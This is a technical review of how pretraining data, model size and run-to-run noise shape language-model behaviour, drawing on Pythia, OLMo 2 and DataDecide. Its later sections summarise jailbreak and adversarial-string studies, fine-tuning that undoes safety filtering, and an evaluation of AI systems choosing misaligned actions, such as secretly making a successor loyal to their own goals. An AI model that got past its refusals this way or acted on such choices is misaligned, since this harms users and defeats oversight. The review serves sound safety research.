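An interaction between data and size combines four average scores, one for each pairing of size and text. Let s be the standard deviation between runs, and let there be n independent runs for each pairing. The variance of an average is s²/n. When quantities are independent, their variances add up even if the quantities themselves are subtracted:

```
variance       = s²/n + s²/n + s²/n + s²/n = 4s²/n
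standard error = 2s / √n
```

The next table applies this formula with s = 2 points. A result is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true interaction of about 2.8 standard errors has an 80% chance of producing a significant result.

| Runs per pairing | Total runs | Standard error | Smallest significant result | Interaction detected 80% of the time |
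|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.0 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 12 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 40 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 32 | 128 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

These figures assume s is known from other experiments. Researchers with one run per pairing cannot estimate s from their own data. With three runs per pairing they can, but the uncertainty in their estimate raises the threshold for a significant result from 4.5 to 5.3 points.

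Interactions are also harder to detect than data effects. The standard error of a data effect at one size is s√(2/n), or 2.8 points for a single pair of runs. An interaction half as large as the data effect takes eight times as many runs per pairing to detect with the same confidence.

For Pythia 410M and 6.9B, detecting an interaction of 2 points by replaying the last 7% of training 32 times per pairing would take about 161,000 A100-hours, more than twice as many as training Pythia 12B from scratch. Replaying the 410M model 73 times per pairing and the 6.9B model 20 times would give the same precision in about 120,000 hours.

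Nadkarni and colleagues report a standard deviation for every condition, so the formula can also be used to check the OLMo 2 results. The standard error of each interaction is the square root of one third of the sum of the four squared standard deviations. This table covers the documents found by BM25, a search method that ranks documents by shared words.

| Test | Interaction, removing documents | Standard error | Interaction, adding documents | Standard error |
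|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 24.2, larger effect in 7B | 2.5 | 32.3, larger effect in 7B | 4.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.8, larger effect in 1B | 4.2 | 12.1, larger effect in 7B | 5.4 |
| SciQ | 11.5, larger effect in 1B | 2.5 | 20.8, larger effect in 7B | 3.1 |

Noise between replays could plausibly explain the difference on OpenBookQA when documents are removed, and it cannot be ruled out when they are added. The other four interactions are more than four standard errors from zero, so chance is unlikely to explain why removing documents affected the 7B model more on MMLU but the 1B model more on SciQ. Differences in the questions and in the amount of edited text could still explain this.

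The gender results, which Nadkarni and colleagues show only in a graph, are much less certain because they are based on only 18 to 91 pairs of sentences. In their unedited replays on the question-answering tests, 10% to 22% of the answers that had been correct at selection were wrong. If each answer on WinoBias has a 10% chance of changing in any one replay, the bias score for N pairs has a standard deviation of √(0.18/N), which is 10 points for 18 pairs and 4.4 points for 91.

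With three runs per condition, the interaction has a standard error of about 7.5 points when masculine pronouns are changed to feminine and 9 points in the reverse experiment. Bias would have to fall by 15 to 18 points more in one model than in the other for the difference to be significant. Scoring a single run on all 783 pairs would give a standard deviation of only 1.5 points under the same assumption, but pairs on which the model shows no bias would dilute the effect of the edit.

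### One checkpoint or several

Branching from a shared checkpoint removes much of the noise. Let h be the standard deviation that comes from different run histories, meaning their initial weights and earlier batches, and let r be the standard deviation between replays from one checkpoint. If a run's history shifts the scores of both branches equally, it cancels when researchers subtract one from the other:

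```
variance of the data effect, two separate runs:         2(h² + r²)
variance of the data effect, two branches of one run:   2r²
```

With h = 2 and r = 1, the standard error falls from 3.2 to 1.4 points. This reduction is the main statistical advantage of a replay over training from scratch. It is largest for short branches, because r is likely to grow as the branches diverge.

The result then holds for only one history. The same edit might lower bias by five points in one run and one point in another. Let d be the standard deviation of the data effect across histories. For k independently trained baselines with m pairs of branches from each,

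```
variance of the average data effect = d²/k + 2r²/(km)
```

With d = 2 and r = 1, the standard error is 2.0 points for sixteen pairs from one checkpoint, but 1.2 points for four pairs that each come from a different baseline. Repeating the replay reduces only the second term. Reducing the first term requires more baselines, and an experiment with one baseline cannot estimate d.

If an edit has a larger effect in Pythia 6.9B than in Pythia 410M, the cause could be model size or something particular to either training run.

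PolyPythias provides ten training runs at each of its five model sizes, so researchers can use these instead of training new baselines. They should check the data files first, because *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* reports that the record of training batches for seed 2 was missing. Researchers who want several runs of a model larger than 410M must train new baselines.

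### What WinoBias and CrowS-Pairs measure

More runs cannot fix a bias test that measures the wrong thing. Such a test can be reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results, but it is not valid, because it does not measure what it is supposed to measure. For example, a long list of badly chosen sentence pairs could produce a very stable score that has little to do with stereotypes.

In 2021, Blodgett and colleagues criticized the validity of CrowS-Pairs. Névéol and colleagues published a revised version in 2022 without the items identified as problematic, and van der Wal and colleagues used that version. The Pythia pronoun experiment also used a revised version, so its scores are not directly comparable with Thakur and colleagues' scores on the original. Removing bad items improves validity but can reduce reliability, because a shorter test gives noisier scores.

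Better test items may not separate stereotypes from a general preference for masculine words. Suppose the stereotyped sentence is the masculine one in 60% of the gender pairs. A model that always gives the masculine sentence a higher probability would score 60% without associating gender with any trait or occupation. Replacing masculine pronouns in the training text could then lower the score just by making masculine words less likely.

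Between roughly training steps 100 and 1,000, the PolyPythias models began to learn grammatical gender and suddenly developed a strong preference for masculine words. Their CrowS-Pairs scores rose around the same time, though less sharply. The increase might reflect stereotypes, the preference for masculine words, or both. Scoring pairs separately by whether the stereotyped sentence is masculine or feminine would help to distinguish these explanations.

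The Pythia and OLMo 2 experiments use different questions about the WinoBias sentences, and a lower score on one version of the test does not imply a lower score on the other.

Both versions also require the model to understand a question. Van der Wal and colleagues found that all their models, up to 410M, performed no better than chance on WinoGrande and the Winograd Schema Challenge, which test similar skills. This strengthens the suspicion that the smaller Pythia models were unlikely to show a data effect on WinoBias.

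The wording of the question may matter too. Nadkarni and colleagues tried several ways of adjusting scores for answer length, which performed comparably on WinoBias. But they used only one question format, so their comparison does not show whether another wording would change the result. If a wording shifts the scores of the edited and unedited models equally, the shift cancels out of the data effect. If only the larger model can interpret the question, the wording can create an apparent interaction between data and model size. Researchers can test for this without new training by scoring the same checkpoints with several wordings and comparing the interactions.

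## Training many data recipes at many model sizes

A replay changes part of one training run. In a grid, researchers train a separate model from random initial weights for each combination of data recipe and model size. Each model uses one recipe throughout training, so the difference between two recipes doesn't depend on how low the learning rate was during an edited stretch or on what the model had already learned from unedited text. With repeated runs, researchers can also estimate the data effect, the size effect and the interaction between them in a single experiment.

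The drawback is still that two recipes usually differ in many properties at once. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) makes this point about studies of web-scale training data, where the choice of corpus is hard to separate from choices about filtering, mixing and scaling.

### Pythia's two copies as a grid

EleutherAI trained Pythia at each of eight sizes on two data recipes, which differ only in whether near-duplicate documents were removed. Biderman and colleagues treated two documents as near-duplicates if their estimated overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was above 0.87. They found no clear improvement in language modeling from removing near-duplicates, although other researchers had reported one.

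Even these two recipes differ in more than duplication, because only the deduplicated models made a partial second pass through their corpus. Comparing the two versions at step 98,000, just before that pass begins, would avoid this difference.

More seriously, the grid has only one run in each cell, so it can't distinguish an interaction between data and size from run-to-run variation. The PolyPythias runs help at 70M, 160M and 410M, but only for the standard Pile. The 2.8B cell of the deduplicated row is also effectively empty because of the apparent labeling error.

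### The DataDecide grid

Magnusson and colleagues released DataDecide in April 2025 to test whether developers can choose training data for a large model by experimenting with small ones. Its 1,050 models, with three seeds for each recipe and size, range from 4M to 1B parameters. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists all 25 recipes. Some groups of recipes isolate a single choice much better than others:

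| Recipes | What differs within the group |
|---|---|
| Dolma 1.7, complete or without code, without math and code, without Reddit, or without Flan | one or two components |
| Dolma 1.7, DCLM-Baseline, and mixtures with 25%, 50% or 75% DCLM-Baseline | proportions of two corpora |
| Falcon and Common Crawl text, unfiltered or reduced to the top 20% or top 10% | strictness of a quality filter |
| Falcon and Common Crawl text, top 10% by three versions of the filter | what the filter treats as good text |
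| C4, FineWeb-Pro, FineWeb-Edu, Falcon | selection, cleaning and deduplication together |

Dolma 1.7 is a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens from sources that developers commonly use, and Flan is a set of tasks written as instructions. Someone studying toxicity might compare a model trained on the complete Dolma with one of the same size trained on the version that leaves out Reddit, a discussion site. Every model of a given size trains on the same number of tokens, so this comparison measures the effect of replacing Reddit with more text from the other sources.

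The five Dolma and DCLM-Baseline recipes let researchers check for a dose-response relationship. If a behavior changes steadily as the share of DCLM-Baseline rises from 0% to 100%, the difference between models trained on the two corpora is unlikely to be an accident of a single run. Researchers still would not know which property of DCLM-Baseline causes the change.

A DataDecide seed sets both the initial weights and the data order, so the suite cannot separate their effects. Magnusson and colleagues finished all three seeds at 1B, but at smaller sizes they limited the second and third seeds to 25% of the computation of a 1B run. By the usual estimate, only the 750M model clearly exceeds this limit. A full 750M run takes about 43% of the computation of a 1B run, so its second and third seeds would stop a little over halfway through. A full 530M run takes about 24%, and a full 300M run about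 8%.

### Decision accuracy

Magnusson and colleagues wanted to know how often small models identify the better of two recipes for a large model. They call this measure decision accuracy. Let P be the set of all pairs of recipes, ŷ a recipe's predicted score and y its actual score at the target size, averaged over three seeds:

```
decision accuracy = (number of pairs in P for which ŷ_A − ŷ_B
                     has the same sign as y_A − y_B) / |P|
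```

The simplest prediction is the score of a small model trained on the same recipe. Suppose three recipes have these invented scores:

| Recipe | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 55 |
| B | 38 | 57 |
| C | 35 | 50 |

The small models correctly predict that A and B will both beat C, but they wrongly predict that A will beat B. Decision accuracy is therefore 2/3, compared with an average of 1/2 for guessing.

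In the main experiment, each model's score was its average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, including MMLU, OpenBookQA and WinoGrande. Ranking the recipes with 150M models correctly predicted which recipe in a pair would score higher at 1B for about 80% of pairs, or about 240 of 300. For each recipe, this took roughly 2% of the computation of a 1B run.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to several small models and extended to a larger one. Their default method first predicts the model's error on a test from its training computation C, and then predicts accuracy from that error:

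```
error    = A / C^α + E
accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k · (error − L₀))) + b
```

The other letters are constants fitted to the results. Error falls toward a floor E as computation increases, and accuracy rises along an S-shaped curve. This method's predictions of the 1B models' accuracy were off by 3.1 percentage points on average. Being off by that much can reverse the order of two recipes with similar scores, unless both predictions are off in the same direction. None of the eight scaling-law methods chose between recipes more accurately than a simple ranking that used the same amount of computation. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) has since used DataDecide to compare six methods, and reports more robust estimates from some that use a statistical model from exam design.

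Results varied widely between tests around the 80% average. On ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, very small models already ranked the recipes well. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions became better than trivial only with partly trained 1B models. The choice of score also matters. When Magnusson and colleagues counted correct answers on two programming tests, small models were nearly useless for ranking recipes. Decision accuracy rose to about 80% when they used the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Bias researchers could make a similar change to CrowS-Pairs by measuring how much more probable the stereotyped sentence is, instead of only counting how often it is more probable.

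### Recipes that change places

The three invented recipes also show how decision accuracy relates to the interaction. For each pair of recipes, the interaction is the gap between them in the large models minus the gap in the small ones.

| Pair | Gap in small models | Gap in large models | Interaction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | +2 | −2 | −4 | wrong |
| A minus C | +5 | +5 | 0 | right |
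| B minus C | +3 | +7 | +4 | right |

The scores of A and B cross as model size increases, so no change of unit can remove their interaction. B and C have an equally large interaction, but it doesn't affect decision accuracy because B stays ahead. Decision accuracy could therefore be 100% even with large interactions between data and size. This matters for safety because a developer may need to know whether a cleaner corpus would reduce toxicity at the target size and by how much.

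A wrong prediction also doesn't prove that two recipes cross. Suppose recipe A is truly one point better than recipe B at both sizes, and scores have a standard deviation of one point between runs. Comparing one small model per recipe will give the wrong order 24% of the time, and comparing averages over three large models per recipe will give it 11% of the time. The two comparisons will then disagree about 30% of the time, even though the recipes never cross.

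Magnusson and colleagues could not resolve this for the real recipes. They argue that the high accuracy of single-size rankings implies relatively few crossings, but they also observe that the fitted trends cross often and acknowledge that real crossings are hard to distinguish from noise. For some recipes, the standard deviation between seeds at 1B was as high as 2 points on most tests. With that much variation and three runs per recipe, two recipes must differ by about 3.2 points at 1B for the difference to be significant. A convincing crossing also requires a significant difference in the opposite direction at the smaller size.

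Scaling laws brought no improvement over ranking recipes at a single size, although in principle they should have an advantage. Magnusson and colleagues note in their summary for the Allen Institute that a fitted curve could show when one recipe improves fast enough to overtake another, which a ranking at one size never can. The lack of improvement suggests either that such crossings are rare in this range of sizes or that the fits are too noisy to show them.

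Evidence from other grids suggests that real interactions between data and model size occur. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that the best filtering rate changes predictably with scale, and a regular trend is harder to attribute to noise than a single crossing. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centered models, also tests whether the best corpus depends on model size, using four sizes from 111M to 1.3B and three English web corpora. Each of the 12 combinations was trained only once, so a crossing among them would be as ambiguous as one between Pythia's two copies.

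### Which tests can separate the recipes

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, expressed how well a test separates recipes as a ratio that researchers can calculate from released checkpoints:

```
signal = (highest score − lowest score among recipes) / average score
noise  = standard deviation over a run's last checkpoints / average score

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise
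```

Across standard multiple-choice tests, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while neither signal nor noise alone was informative. Heineman and colleagues measured noise as the variation in scores between checkpoints because this requires no further training. To check this choice, they trained twenty 1B models, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Tests whose scores varied more between checkpoints also tended to vary more between these models.

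Researchers could calculate the ratio for a bias or toxicity test before starting a larger study. This would only be a first check, because they can't detect a stable difference between two runs from the fluctuation near the end of one. Heineman and colleagues evaluated 30 tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, but no safety tests.

### What is known about safety in DataDecide

The original DataDecide evaluation didn't measure safety either. No published study appears to have scored the grid for bias, toxicity or truthfulness. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced the DCLM-Baseline corpus, includes toxicity and bias scores for a model trained on it. That model generated about as much toxic text as models such as Llama and Mistral, but those models differ from it in many ways besides their data.

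The released DataDecide models are not trained to refuse harmful requests. In a later study, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the 1B models from all 25 recipes identical safety training, then tested them on 3,212 harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals. They used all three pretraining runs of each recipe and repeated the safety training with two seeds, for a total of 150 models. A separate program judged whether each response was a refusal.

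They divided the variance in how often the models failed to refuse into three parts:

| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run within a recipe | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Seed of the safety training | 19% | 11% to 37% |

By the best estimate, the recipe matters most, but the intervals are so wide that the pretraining run could matter more. When two recipes were compared using one model each, the models came out in the opposite order from the recipes' six-model averages 23.4% of the time. Those averages include the models being compared, so the error rate against independent averages would probably be higher. The 23.4% rate is about the same as the error rate when 150M models are used to choose the better recipe for the ability tests at 1B, although here all the models were the same size.

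The recipe had much less effect on which requests got past a model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues calculated how closely two models agreed from one request to the next. The average correlation was 0.984 for two models built on the same pretraining run, 0.811 for models from different runs of the same recipe, and 0.779 for models from different recipes. A researcher who tests one model per recipe could easily attribute a specific weakness to the data when it comes from that particular run.

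They also trained one 1B model twice more on their own machines with its original seed. Models built on these runs and on the original correlated with each other at 0.844 on average, only slightly more than models from runs with new seeds did. This is strong evidence that rounding differences can grow over a full training run until they matter nearly as much as a new seed. In further runs, sharing only the initial weights or only the data order had no detectable effect on agreement. The initial weights did matter in Tang and colleagues' subliminal-learning experiments, but those measured whether one model could pass a preference to another.

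The refusal study includes 150M and 300M models for only one recipe, so it can't estimate whether the gap between two recipes changes with model size. It can show that pretraining runs differ at every size tested. The judging program also missed many refusals. By its labels, the models failed to refuse 53% of the time, but a check against human labels lowered the estimate to 28%.

### Splitting the variance into four parts

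A full safety study of the grid would treat each model's score as a sum of five terms:

```
score = overall average
        + recipe term
        + size term
        + interaction term for that recipe at that size
        + run term
```

The run term includes the seed and rounding differences. An invented example with three recipes, two sizes and three runs per combination shows how the calculation works. Each number is the percentage of responses that contain toxic language, averaged over the three runs.

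| Recipe | Small | Large | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| Average | 5 | 9 | 7 |

Recipe C is 1 point above the overall average of 7, and the large models are 2 points above it. Without an interaction, the large model trained on C should score 7 + 1 + 2 = 10. It scores 11, so the interaction term is 1 point. The variation from each source is the sum of its squared terms over all 18 runs. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 2 points.

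| Source | Sum of squares | Share | Expected from run-to-run variation alone | Share after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 36 | 21% | 8 | 17% |
| Size | 72 | 43% | 4 | 40% |
| Interaction | 12 | 7% | 8 | 2% |
| Run | 48 | 29% | 48 | 40% |

The correction is needed because chance differences between runs also make the averages for recipes and sizes differ. Chance adds an expected 2² = 4 to the sum of squares for each independent comparison. There are two independent comparisons for recipe, one for size, two for the interaction and twelve for runs. The correction subtracts the expected chance contribution from each of the first three rows and adds the total to the last.

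Most of the apparent interaction could be chance. Its sum of squares per comparison is 6, which is 1.5 times the run-to-run value of 4. In an experiment this small, the ratio would have to reach 3.9 to be significant. Recipes B and C change order between model sizes in the table, but that reversal may not be real. With only one run per combination, as in Pythia's two copies, we could not separate the interaction from run-to-run variation, and the last two rows would become one.

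DataDecide is large enough for a much better test. Using all 25 recipes at 90M, 150M, 300M and 1B, with three runs each, would give 300 models and 72 independent comparisons for the interaction instead of two. If the standard deviation between runs is again 2 points, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting interaction terms with a standard deviation of only 0.9 points. It could show that recipes respond differently to size even if no single crossing were significant. The checkpoints are public, so no pretraining would be needed.

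An analysis of bias scores has to account for variation between training runs. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) examines BERT models pretrained with different random seeds, each then trained several times on a task that involves working out what pronouns refer to. On a gender-bias measure based on Winogender, the averages for different pretraining seeds had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with the 0.05 expected if the seed made no difference. Many further training runs confirmed that one seed was different. The BERT models themselves therefore seem to have differed in bias, whereas van der Wal and colleagues suspected that unreliable tests explained the scatter in Pythia's bias scores.

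Studies that fine-tune models before testing them need another variance term. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021), for example, uses separate variances for the pretraining seed, the fine-tuning seed and the choice of checkpoint. Researchers should also estimate run-to-run variation separately at each model size, because a single value could be wrong for both the smallest and the largest models.

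Even a well-estimated share describes only the recipes and sizes in the grid. Adding much larger models would probably increase the share due to size. DataDecide stops at 1B parameters and 100 billion tokens, while LAION's *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01* provides comparison runs on several datasets at 1.3B and 1.7B parameters, with up to a trillion tokens. The share due to data depends just as much on the choice of recipes. Developers built most of DataDecide's corpora to produce capable models, and none of the 25 recipes deliberately varies the amount of toxic or hazardous text. A small data share would mean that these corpora have similar effects on safety, but a corpus with far more harmful text could still produce a very different model.

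## Models trained from scratch with and without harmful text

Developers often filter toxic text out of their training data so that the model will produce less of it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre and others, 2023) tested this practice. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites that study as evidence that filtering makes a model less toxic but also harder to train to handle toxic requests properly. According to *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), filtering also made the models worse at recognizing toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects.

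Several teams have since trained models from scratch with and without a particular kind of text. Li and colleagues varied the amount of toxic text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied text about how AI systems behave. Each of the three teams used a single model size, so they could measure the effect of the data but not whether that effect changes with size.

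Rathi and Radford removed medical text from the training data for models of several sizes, and Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested general quality filters, also at several model sizes. Both designs can estimate an interaction, the difference between the data effects at two sizes. Neither team measured toxicity or misaligned answers.

| Study | Model sizes | What differs between runs | What stays the same | Interaction with size |
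|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 1B | 0% to 25% toxic forum posts | amount of clean text | no |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9B | documents on hazardous biology kept or removed | total tokens, architecture | no |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9B | text about AI removed, or about 1% synthetic text added | architecture, most of the text | no |
| Rathi and Radford | 61M to 1.8B | medical words or documents kept or removed | text source, training method | yes, for prediction error on medical text |
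| Mohri and colleagues | 15M to 7B | a web sample, unfiltered or filtered | the original web sample | yes, for prediction error on general text |

### Toxic text and later detoxification

Li and colleagues trained OLMo-1B models on mixtures of C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained two models with different seeds for each mixture. They kept the amount of C4 text constant so that a shortage of clean text could not explain any harm. The total training text therefore grew with the 4chan share, from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens, or about 28%.

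A model with more 4chan text was also trained on more tokens. Li and colleagues checked whether this affected general ability by comparing checkpoints with equal numbers of training tokens. Accuracy on MMLU was 31.2% with no toxic text, 32.8% with 20% toxic text and 31.4% with 25%. They report no such check for toxicity.

To measure toxicity, they had the models continue 3,000 prompts from each of two collections, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts. Perspective API, a widely used automatic rating tool, scored the continuations from 0 to 100. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic:

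- a prompt that asks for respectful output;
- supervised fine-tuning, which continues training on example answers;
- direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers;
- steering, which changes the model's internal numbers while it generates text.

For steering, the researchers first trained a simple classifier on the output of each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. The classifiers show which heads' outputs best separate toxic from harmless text, and in which direction the two differ. While the model generates text, the method shifts the outputs of the 30 best heads in the harmless direction.

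| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% toxic data | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean data | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

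Before any further training, the toxic text raised the ToxiGen score by 8.1 points. After DPO, the effect reversed, and the model trained on toxic text scored 11.4 points lower than the model trained without it. A researcher who tested the models only before further training would therefore recommend the opposite filtering policy. After supervised fine-tuning, the two models differed by only about two points, which could be run-to-run variation.

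Steering also damages general language ability, especially in the model trained on toxic text. Strong steering raised prediction error on ordinary web text from 2.60 to 2.88 in the clean model and from 2.62 to 3.23 in the model trained on toxic text. A fairer comparison uses settings that cause similar damage, such as strong steering of the clean model and medium steering of the other, which has an error of 2.85. At these settings, the model trained on toxic text scores 8.2 on ToxiGen, against 19.8 for the clean model, but does slightly worse on Real Toxicity Prompts, at 14.3 against 13.3. For steering, the benefit of toxic training text is therefore clear only on ToxiGen. The DPO result is stronger because the two models had almost the same prediction error, 2.71 and 2.73, and the one trained on toxic text scored far lower on both tests.

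Li and colleagues also tried an automated attack that searches for strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests against the clean model and 38.5% against the model trained with harmful text. That difference is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

Their explanation is that a model with too little toxic text does not represent toxicity separately from other things. A network can represent more features than it has internal dimensions, but then the directions it uses for them must overlap. For features with directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each of length 1, they define

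```
entanglement of feature i = largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j
```

An entanglement of 0 means that the feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 means that it is the same as another feature's direction or exactly opposite to it. If a feature is strongly entangled, pushing the model along its direction also affects another feature.

A test of this idea used a tiny network with four dimensions and 12 features. Even the most evenly spread arrangement of 12 directions in four dimensions has an entanglement of √(8/44), or 0.43. In the trained networks, most features had an entanglement of about 0.8, and the rare features were more entangled. Adding training data for the rare features lowered their entanglement to about that of the others.

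The evidence from OLMo is less direct because Li and colleagues measured classifier accuracy instead of entanglement. Classifiers trained on the heads of the model with 25% toxic text were, on average, about one percentage point more accurate than those for the clean model. More heads also reached high accuracy, which matters more for steering.

At all three steering strengths, toxicity was lowest when 10% of the training text was toxic and rose at higher percentages. Li and colleagues expect the best share of toxic text to depend on the model and the amount of data, and they advise developers to determine it by experiment. A larger model has more dimensions, so it might need less toxic text to separate toxicity from other features. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with a second model size. Each of the original training runs took less than 12 hours on 16 H100 processors.

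### Removing hazardous and medical knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to make a model that would lack knowledge of hazardous biology even if someone trained it further. This matters for models with public weights, because their developers can't stop users from modifying them.

The filter has two stages. The first flags every document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. The second uses a small language model trained to classify whether a flagged document is about the unwanted subject. The strong version of the filter skips the second stage and removes everything flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in midtraining. The weak version does the same in the main phase but uses both filter stages in midtraining, where it removed 5.0%.

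All models had 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture as Pythia 6.9B. Each trained on 550 billion tokens, so the models trained on filtered data repeated a little of the remaining text to reach that total. Even applying both filtering stages throughout training added less than 1% to the total computation. Each training run took about 15,600 H100-hours.

The test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological threats. The questions are harmless in themselves and stand in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, so a high score does not prove that a model knows the subject. O'Brien and colleagues removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone, leaving 868. In a second version, with 1,076 questions, the model assigns a probability to each answer without being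 shown the alternatives.

| Training text | 868 harder questions | Answers scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | |

Filtering lowered the models' scores to about chance on the second version of the test but not on the first. Either some knowledge remains or the models can still use clues in the answer options. To find out whether filtering had lowered scores only by removing practice with multiple-choice questions, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice documents. Both scores rose by about two points, so the gap between them barely changed.

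The study trained only one model with each version of the filter, but two other combinations of the filter's stages gave similar results. All four filtered models scored at least 6 points lower than the unfiltered one on the first version of the test and at least 9 points lower on the second, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The small differences in general ability are much less certain, because scores on LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word, ranged from 47% to 54% among the filtered models alone.

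To test whether the effect of filtering would last, the researchers trained the finished models on 305 million tokens of specialized biology papers, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood this much better than unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, which disrupts a finished model's internal representations of an unwanted subject. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores.

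The filtered models still answered well when O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no model withstood further training combined with a supplied passage.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest studying whether these results depend on model size. Rathi and Radford have partly done so, although they trained models only up to 1.8 billion parameters and removed medical knowledge instead of hazardous biology. They wanted to keep related subjects such as biology.

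They compared three methods. Document filtering removes whole documents. Loss masking keeps medical words as context but does not train the model to predict them. Token removal also replaces those words with a placeholder, so the model never processes them. The last two methods can target a few medical sentences in a document about farming and leave the rest unchanged. For the same increase in prediction error on medical text, they damaged performance on biology text less than document filtering did.

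To compare sizes, Rathi and Radford estimated how much less computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the filtered model's error on medical text. Let L be that error, known as the loss, and let C be the computation used for training. If both losses follow straight lines on a graph with logarithmic axes, then

```
unfiltered training:  L = A · C^(−α)
filtered training:    L = B · C^(−β)

slowdown = C / (computation for the same L without filtering)
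         = (B/A)^(1/α) · C^(1 − β/α)
```

If α and β are equal, the slowdown is the same at every scale and there is no interaction in this unit. Rathi and Radford found that β was smaller than α, so the slowdown grew with scale. For the 1.8B models, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal.

These slowdowns can be converted to model sizes because training text grew in proportion to model size, so computation grew roughly with the square of size. A slowdown of 30 means that the filtered 1.8B model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. For a slowdown of 7,000, the equivalent unfiltered model would have about 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the series has 61 million, so the 7,000 figure seems to rely on extending the unfiltered line beyond the measured range. The growth of the effect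 is better established because it also appears with document filtering, where the equivalent model is well within that range.

The 1.8B models trained on filtered data also scored near chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine, including other sciences. The smaller models were too weak for these exams even without filtering. Rathi and Radford therefore established the interaction between filtering and model size for prediction error, but not for the ability to answer medical questions.

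By another measure, filtering became less effective as models grew. Rathi and Radford trained the filtered models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered ones. Larger models needed a smaller share of their original training compute to catch up. But that original compute grew almost 900-fold from the smallest model to the largest, so the absolute amount of retraining, which is needed to estimate the compute an attack would take, could have increased even as the share fell.

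### Text about how AI systems behave

Training data contains many descriptions of AI systems, from technical papers about deception to films about murderous computers. Tice and colleagues tested whether a model asked to act as an AI assistant imitates these systems. They trained four 6.9B models, starting with O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model as it was before midtraining.

The second model's training data left out most text about AI, along with text that describes other intelligent nonhuman characters negatively. This filtering affected 9.3% of documents in the main stage of training and 7.9% in midtraining, and repeated text from the rest of the corpus replaced what was removed. The third and fourth models trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% of synthetic documents. The third model's synthetic documents showed AI systems choosing harmful actions, and the fourth model's showed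 AI systems choosing the actions their developers would want.

The test has 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the system's own goals. Choosing at random gives 50% misaligned answers. Tice and colleagues had generated synthetic documents about situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, with an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. They generated none for the other 1,503.

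| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% misaligned | 40% misaligned |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

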